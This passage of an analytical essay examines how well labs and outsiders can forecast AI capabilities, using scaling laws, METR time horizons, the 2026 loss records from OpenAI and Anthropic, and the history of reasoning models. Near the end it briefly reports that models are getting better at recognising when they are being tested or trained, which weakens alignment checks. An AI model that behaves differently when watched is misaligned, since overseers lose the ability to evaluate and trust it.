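A lab can therefore forecast RL gains most safely for the rest of a stable run, on more problems of the same kind. Published experiments suggest that this forecast can be accurate to within a few points once the run has used a third to a half of its compute. The lab can make the forecast while the run is still private, but outsiders can't, because they lack the early pass rates and the problems. For a new base model or domain, the lab needs new trial runs and separate tests, and its staff may have little more to go on than a general expectation that RL will help.

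## What outsiders can predict from released models

Outsiders can't see a lab's private experiments, but they can study everything that labs have released. This public record covers hundreds of training recipes and shows how models score after all their training. But the released models don't form a controlled experiment, because they differ in data, architecture and later training all at once. Developers also often don't disclose how much compute they used.

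### Comparing models from many developers

It is possible to fit a scaling law to such a mixture without training anything, as Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed with about 100 public models. A model that does well on one exam usually does well on others, so a few numbers per model can reproduce most of a long table of scores. These numbers describe the model's general capability. Within one family of models, each of them rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

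capability = θ × log(*C*) + ν

Here θ and ν are constants that express how efficiently that family's developer turns compute into capability. An S-curve then converts capability into a score on a particular test, as in a capability index. If one family needs three times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, their scores form two separate curves when plotted against compute but a single curve when plotted against capability.

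This solves part of the problem with emergent abilities. A small model that scores zero on a hard test still has a place on the capability scale, because it scores above zero on easier tests. Ruan found that several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed smooth S-curves, and that small models were enough to predict them. GPT-4's scores on simpler tests also closely predicted its performance on multi-step agent tasks. But outsiders have those simpler scores only after a model is released, so for a model still in training, they first have to guess its general capability.

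Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves, on six benchmarks. The very best score at each level of compute might be a fluke, so they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed:

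attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ *C*)))

Here y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, *L* is how far it can rise, and *a* and *b* set where and how steeply it rises. The fitting program penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so the fitted curve runs near the top of the points, with about 2% of the models above it.

For 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, the curves give these attainable scores:

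| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To test whether such curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period, and checked it against models from the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models scored above the curve. These are also the tests where base models score well below the attainable level, so later training has the most to add, whereas on MMLU-Pro base models are already close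 to that level.

The test was fairly easy because each forecast looked only about three months ahead and stayed within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. The two-point error also measures only the share of models above the curve, not how far above it they were. Even a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. An outsider can use such a curve to judge what a mid-sized model should achieve, but has much less reason to trust it for a model larger than any yet released.

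### Forecasting by date

Since developers often keep compute secret, many outsiders forecast capabilities from release dates. They need a measure that remains useful for longer than a single benchmark, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which can span many years because its tests overlap. Suppose an old test separates models A and B, and a newer one separates B from C. B's results on both tests let forecasters compare A with C. They then fit a line through the record-setting scores by release date.

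Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, so at that rate the record would reach about 166 by autumn 2026. The record did reach 166, which is the score Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The match is a little lucky, because the margin of error on a single model's score is several points.

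The overall score would have been a poor predictor of programming ability, though. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

Forecasts for single tests have larger errors. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated public results to models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, which Zhang and colleagues call BBH, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Apple's researchers, who controlled the recipe, had an average error of 2 points when extrapolating slightly less far. The tests were different, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much a private ladder improves forecasts.

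Forecasts of agents' abilities have been about as accurate when the trend held. In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real programs. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

The most closely watched trend is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon grows exponentially, so a forecast depends mainly on how long it takes to double. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in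 2024 and 135 days in 2025. More recent estimates are around four months. For a model that starts at five hours, the choice makes a large difference within a year:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| 210 days | 17 hours |
| 185 days | 20 hours |
| 135 days | 33 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours |

Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She leaned towards the long-run trend and guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December.

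Forecasters have also expected jumps that did not come. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that much larger RL runs might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump, so extrapolating the recent trend would have been more accurate than predicting one.

### Why current models are harder to measure

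Cotra's forecast soon became hard to score because METR was running out of suitable tasks. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so forecasts of 10 and 60 hours would both have been consistent with the result.

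The problem got worse with the next models. In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. But without an upper limit, the test results are also consistent with a model well above the trend, so they are weak evidence that the trend still held.

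METR responded in November 2026 with a broader set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' ability to do AI research work was growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

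To calibrate longer tasks, somebody has to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. METR has had to estimate many of those times. Open-ended tasks are also harder to score because no program can check the answer. Yet they matter most for the claim that AI will soon do AI research, because choosing a research direction is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

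Cotra questions whether a time horizon measured in months would mean much. People can divide a month-long software project into pieces and work on them in parallel, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size.

Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its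 harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 models. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress through the 2-to-30-minute range would seem sudden even if models were not improving unusually fast.

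Even a correct forecast of the time horizon may be a poor guide to how well a model does everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) estimated from ECI scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from tasks in the internal data that are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Still, a model with a 27-hour horizon will probably do worse at office work than that figure suggests.

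### When the trend changes speed

Trend forecasts fail worst when the trend changes. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to 15, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. A forecast that extended the old ECI trend would have been about 7 points too low after a year. The estimated ECI break is five months before the first reasoning models came out, which suggests either that something else contributed or, more simply, that scattered release dates don't locate a break very precisely. Epoch AI also found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply.

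A record line follows whichever lab is ahead, so it can hide what individual labs are doing. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, separates the ECI scores by lab. The 2024 break was in OpenAI's scores, and Anthropic's did not change in the same way at the time. Anthropic's break came in late 2025, when its rate of progress also roughly doubled. Its earlier rate had been slightly higher than OpenAI's, so it then caught up and took the lead.

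According to nostalgebraist, both labs sped up once, at different times, when each began to use RL on a large scale. If this interpretation is right, the industry has not doubled its speed twice, and Anthropic's speedup is no reason to expect another.

A shift of training compute to RL could plausibly produce a single speed-up. A lab that devotes 1% of its training compute to RL can increase RL compute fiftyfold by moving half of the budget there. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the whole budget, and if scores rise with the logarithm of RL compute, gains from this source should slow. However, OpenAI's line has not yet shown a clear slowdown. Outsiders also cannot see when Anthropic expanded its RL. The company released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires the large expansion to have come some months later.

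The rival explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used unpublished company data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

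Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. METR noted that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. A doubled slope looks the same on a public chart whether it came from RL, from AI doing research, or from an unusually large increase in training compute, a possibility that *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised about one strong result earlier in 2026. However, Anthropic's new rate should hold steady or decline if RL caused the change, but keep rising if AI is speeding up research, as the models get better at it.

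Most public forecasters had not expected the pace that METR described. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, their own forecasting model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with its most aggressive settings. The lower end of METR's estimate would have been much less surprising, so the size of the miss depends on where in that range the true value lies.

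Outsiders need time to notice a break even after it has happened. If the rate rises from 8 ECI points a year to 15, the new line is only 3.5 points above the old one after six months. The 90% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score was almost 7 points wide, so one or two good models at that stage could be noise. The delay is longer if a lab withholds its best models. Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public scores alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a one-time jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old rate. He thought that argument failed once the chart included Anthropic's internal models.

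## Loss and capability records that the labs disclosed in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its main models since 2022. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Labs rarely share such data, as Kaplan remarked when releasing Anthropic's. With the two records, researchers can check directly whether the loss of frontier models has tracked their capabilities.

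### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki's post covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each one before its later training, on a fixed set of code from the company's own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. It has tracked a score of this kind privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That article and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) give these values:

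| Model or event | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

In the last row, the model would be about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

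Pachocki thinks loss tracks intelligence because he believes intelligence comes from pretraining. In his view, the methods labs apply afterwards mostly draw on what the pretrained model has already learned, and surprising new abilities emerge mainly when that model gets better at predicting text. He also points out that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's loss. On this view, a reasoning model makes better use of its base model without predicting text any better.

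*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four limits of pretraining loss as a measure. Losses are hard to compare across labs. They are not tied to the evaluations a lab can act on, so staff cannot tell from a loss of 0.76 whether a model can break into a bank's network. They do not reflect advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows the irreducible loss, the floor below which loss cannot fall.

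It is hard to say how large an improvement is when the floor is unknown. Suppose a lab's loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.50, the reducible part of the loss has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.26. With an exponent like Chinchilla's (0.155), the lab would have needed about 16 times the compute to achieve this with an unchanged recipe. If the floor is 0.65, the reducible part has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.11, which would have taken about 200 times the compute.

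OpenAI's loss has fallen unevenly. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, was the main exception in those years. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5, GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still.

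*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to these points, leaving out the internal model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give ratios from four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

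The first of those lines averages a sharp drop and a long plateau, so OpenAI never progressed at 0.022 a year for long. If the fit began with GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, the early line would be flatter and the acceleration would look larger. However, part of the fall in early 2026 only brought OpenAI back to the loss it had reached with GPT-4.5 a year before. A line through only the models that set a new low in loss would show a smaller acceleration.

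### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan's reply set OpenAI's losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out GPT-4o and o3, and The Rupture Brief picks out GPT-4o and o1:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same | 149 |

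The index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that much of what makes models capable is not reflected in loss.

GPT-4.5's loss was clearly lower than o3's, so anyone who ranked OpenAI's models of early 2025 by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first. But o3, which came out seven weeks later, was much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI had focused mainly on pretraining for GPT-4.5 and mainly on RL for o3.

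Pachocki could accept all of this. If RL harnesses what a base model has learned, then a model with more RL can beat one with a better base and less RL, and the best results should come from combining a better base with more RL. The mathematics results at a loss of 0.76 fit that account, because the model had a much better base than o3's and the company had already spent two years on reasoning training, but they do not show how much each contributed.

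Open-weight models allow a rough estimate of how much progress doesn't show up in the loss. In Ivanov's sample, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight record did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress would not have been visible from the losses alone. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the closed labs. At OpenAI, the share must have been much higher between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because the loss was almost flat while the models improved enormously.

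The disagreement matters for policy. Pachocki published the record to argue that developers should agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan replied that a cap on pretraining alone would lead labs to put more into RL, which may be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a lab could reach that level without any improvement in its pretraining loss.

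### Why one lab's loss cannot be set beside another's

A model's loss per token depends on how its tokeniser splits the text. Two models that assign the same probability to a 1,000-character passage of code have the same total loss, say 225 nats. If the first model's tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.90 nats per token. If the second model's tokeniser splits it into 375 tokens, its loss is 0.60, so the second model looks far stronger even though both predicted the code equally well.

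The two labs do differ in this way. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its losses are lower. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy, which is true for the tokeniser. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.225 for both models in the example. Ivanov made this kind of correction before comparing open-weight models.

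Differences in test text are harder to correct for, because each lab tests its models on its own private code, and some code is more predictable than other code. Even a mediocre model gets a low loss on a codebase full of standard patterns and boilerplate. Correcting for this requires running both labs' models on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

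Loss would also become less trustworthy once a rule depended on it. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but they might have more trouble with a lab that changed its training objective or data for partly legitimate reasons. A lab that uses loss privately to forecast its next model has no motive to distort it.

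For now, outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves. METR compared them after Anthropic published its curve, in an update that Techkoll describes. Like OpenAI's loss, Anthropic's seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been relatively flat.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

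Some of the acceleration could be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and an improvement of 0.05 would have appeared on the chart as less than 0.01.

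An error like that would have hidden progress in 2024, making the plateau look too flat and the acceleration too large. Correcting it would lower METR's ratio from seven to about four in this example. The error could not produce a steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised a separate worry that the curve measures loss on code, while recent models have been trained with more focus on code. If OpenAI put more code into its training mix, its models would get better at predicting code without necessarily improving at anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the mix among the things labs are likely to keep working on. Ord's explanation would also explain why general capability indexes did not start improving faster when the loss did.

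Ivanov's results are some evidence against the curve's shape being an artefact of the test data. He measured the open-weight models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all more recent than their training data, and the three sets of losses correlated strongly. But each set combined three datasets, and individual datasets did not always agree so well. OpenAI's test uses a single codebase, and the company acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be. The mathematics results make it unlikely that only the measurement changed.

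*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the break in METR's chart. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then several delayed improvements arrived together. The break coincides with a model known internally as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. He also called GPT-5.5 the result of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

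In gw's proposed sequence, OpenAI first fixed whatever had been holding up its large runs. It then applied two years of accumulated research, most of it done by people in the usual way. Finally, it scaled up in a few stages, which may have overlapped, using chips it had acquired in the meantime but not yet used in a bigger pretraining run. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put a very large run at three to four months, which fits within that interval.

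gw does not claim to know that this is right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat, and thinks METR should have included it. The loss record gives it some support. If OpenAI had been stuck, one would expect its curve to be flat before 2026 and Anthropic's to keep falling, which is what METR found. The return to GPT-4.5's level with GPT-5.5 also looks more like a company catching up with itself than like a sudden discovery.

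Better recipes and more compute both contributed to that improvement, but the published curve plots loss against date, so it doesn't separate their effects. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. There, models that used more compute with an unchanged recipe would lie on one smooth curve, and a model with a better recipe would fall below it. Only OpenAI's staff can draw that chart, so outsiders can't tell whether the next improvement depends on another research advance or only on a larger cluster.

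AI help with research is the explanation with the largest consequences, and the evidence for it comes mostly from METR's assessment of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the assessment cited nothing decisive. If AI help were also the main cause of falling losses, Anthropic should show a break at least as sharp as OpenAI's, but its break is weaker. Pachocki describes an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as a possibility for 2027, so he probably does not think one caused the improvements of 2026.

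Delayed work arriving together therefore seems the most likely main cause. AI help may have added to the effect, but nobody outside the labs can estimate by how much. Which explanation is right matters a good deal for a forecast. At the rate since February 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, it would take about two years and eight months to reach 0.70 and three years and eight months to reach 0.68. gw's explanation implies that the fall should slow once the backlog runs out, but it need not slow if AI is speeding up the research.

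### Why the capability indexes show no matching break

METR found no break in either Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) or its own (MCI) when OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast, although a break would be expected if loss measures intelligence. The clearest change of pace in OpenAI's capability scores came about two years earlier, while its loss was nearly flat. It was an acceleration in the ECI that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 and that nostalgebraist traced to OpenAI's models.

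Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason in a research note on December 5. Models differ both in the quality of their base model and in how much they gain from using more output tokens to think or work for longer. Increasing that gain can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models, and both indexes let models use output tokens freely, so the scores reflect their combined effect.

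Suppose that in 2025 better use of tokens added 13 points to an index and better base models added 2, and that in 2026 token use added 7 and base models added 8. The index would have risen by 15 points in both years, even though the contribution from pretraining quadrupled.

The explanation requires one kind of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. That would be somewhat coincidental, but less so if a company has a fixed number of researchers and chips and moves them from one to the other. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports.

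An older Epoch AI result fits this idea. When reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on every measure in its study except the one from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. These limits leave a model less opportunity to gain from working for longer. Epoch AI's other possible explanation is that labs had not aimed their RL at this kind of task. The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2026, and if METR is right, tests that restrict output should now show a clearer acceleration than the ECI does.

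Loss and the ECI may bend at different times partly because of their scales, even if both measure the same underlying progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. It compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence, but not linearly. A 0.1 fall in loss might therefore correspond to a small gain in capability in one part of the range and a large gain in another.

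The ECI is also too noisy to rule out a modest change. If its growth had risen from 15 points a year to 20 in February 2026, the highest score by November would be less than 4 points above the old trend, and the margin of error on one model's score can be almost that large. A doubling of the growth rate would have added 11 points, which would be hard to miss. The highest score across all labs also need not reflect OpenAI's progress, since Anthropic had taken the lead by then.

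### Whether the curve would have shown which abilities were coming

In mid-2024, an OpenAI employee with early access to the loss curve would have seen that it was flat. Extending it would have suggested slow progress, just before o1 and o3 brought some of the largest gains on record in mathematics and programming. In early 2025, the curve would have suggested that GPT-4.5 was the company's most important model. Both conclusions would have been wrong, or at least badly incomplete, because the important changes were in reinforcement learning.

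In early 2026 the curve would have been a good guide. The drop in loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 is about 1.8 times the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so an employee who expected the loss to fall that far had reason to expect a very large step in capability. Pachocki seems to have reasoned similarly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, he told reporters to expect "pretty significant improvements in the short term" and "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder. The public indexes showed no break in trend, so a forecaster who relied on them would have had less reason to predict such improvements.

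He was right, but he did not say that the improvements would include solutions to open problems in mathematics. He could not have inferred that from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 either. That step had brought better exam results and more reliable programs, and a forecaster who reasoned from its size might equally have predicted a breakthrough in biology or in writing novels. OpenAI could link the figure of 0.76 to mathematics only after a model at that level had produced the results.

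Yudkowsky's reply to the curve is that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on it. A dated internal forecast that matched an ability to a loss would refute this, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one. Kaplan, who has worked on scaling laws since 2020, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Both statements can be true, because Kaplan means strength as a general quality, and a lab can forecast that well enough to choose between two training runs without knowing what the better model will be able to do. GPT-4o and o3 also show how much a model can still change after pretraining.

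Pachocki's forecast for the next step names a window of 0.68 to 0.70, which is 0.06 to 0.08 below the level of the mathematics results, about as far as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5. He does not know which abilities will appear there, but he expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well and models to become better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. OpenAI has already observed both changes in its existing models, so it can extrapolate from a trend for these but not for the new abilities.

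## Whether insiders foresaw reasoning models

By mid-2024, some OpenAI employees had known for about a year, from results they had seen, that a new training method was working, although the company's flat loss curve gave little reason to expect a leap in ability. Reasoning models are therefore a good test of how much warning a lab gets when progress comes from a new method instead of a larger model.

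Insiders could have foreseen reasoning models by predicting the method before anyone had tried it, seeing early results before the public did, or knowing how much the method would eventually improve models. There is strong evidence only that they saw early results.

### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | OpenAI begins experiments with giving models more compute to answer, then works on reasoning | No |
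| May 2023 | OpenAI publishes research on checking a model's reasoning step by step | Yes |
| Mid-2023 | OpenAI's RLSlow project gets its first convincing results | No |
| November 2023 | Reuters reports a breakthrough at OpenAI, which becomes known as Q* | Partly |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | Yes |
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | Yes |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and describes how it trained the model | Yes |

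The May 2023 paper was *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong, and the team trained a second model on the labels to act as a checker. When the checker picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, it chose a correct one 78% of the time. A checker trained only on final answers did so 72% of the time. The team said they had deliberately not used RL to improve the model that wrote the solutions, but called doing so a natural next step.

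Six months later, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed sources who said that several researchers had written to OpenAI's board shortly before it dismissed Sam Altman, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) gives the project's name as Q*. The system reportedly did well on grade-school mathematics, which made the alarm hard for outsiders to understand. Other accounts soon disputed parts of the story, though Altman called it an "unfortunate leak".

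In the summer of 2024, press reports described Strawberry as the new name for Q*. When OpenAI released o1 that September, Metz (2024) reported that staff had called it Strawberry.

### A hunch about the method

People at OpenAI expected something like reasoning models years before they had one. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalls that experiments with using more compute to answer questions were starting around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, and that work on reasoning followed in 2021. McGrew compares the problem to multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do with a scratch pad but not in their heads. Early models had no scratch pad. They also had few examples of thinking to copy, since people mostly publish only their finished answers, so a model would have to learn for itself how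 to think.

Noam Brown reached a similar view from building AI systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he says that letting those systems think before acting improved them as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. In late 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Brown told its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that superintelligence was a long way off because language models had no general way to reason, a problem he expected to take a long time to solve. Sutskever agreed about the gap but thought it might not be so hard to fill, and Brown now says his guess was wrong.

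In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown says that the path to o1 was never clear and that much of the earlier research did not pan out. Many of Brown's colleagues were interested in RL because they expected to run short of text before chips and hoped RL would let a model learn more from the same data. Lightman, who had spent years trying to teach language models mathematics, had less conviction than Brown at the start. Akkaya had joined OpenAI believing that robotics was the way forward.

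These recollections also come from people whose idea succeeded. OpenAI had other hunches in 2021, and interviewers rarely seek out the staff behind the ones that failed. A forecaster who saw the company's full list of research ideas that year would have found reasoning on it but had little basis for ranking it above the rest.

### Early sight of the results

There is much better evidence that staff saw results long before the public did. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the first convincing results to mid-2023. He and his colleague Szymon Sidor spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". Brown became convinced in about October or November 2023.

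Lightman gives no date, but he describes what changed his mind. A model trained with the new method scored higher on mathematics than any of the special-purpose systems he and his colleagues had built. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and went back to try another approach. Lightman had doubted that a model would ever do that if it only predicted one token after another.

Pachocki's date puts insiders about 14 months ahead of the public, and Brown's puts them about 10 or 11 months ahead. Buck also gets 10 months, counting from the Q* reports. Those reports are valuable because they were published at the time, whereas the interviews and Pachocki's essay came after o1 had succeeded. Even if Reuters got the letter wrong, somebody was telling journalists in November 2023 about a mathematical reasoning result that had excited OpenAI's researchers.

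Employees who saw the results still disagreed about what they meant. OpenAI had fewer chips then, so scaling up the new method meant taking compute from other projects. According to Brown, staff argued over whether the company was focusing on the method too much and whether the gains would carry over to other kinds of tasks. One colleague with extensive inside information wrongly concluded that OpenAI was overestimating the method, and left for a competing lab after the discovery but before the announcement.

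### How far the method would go

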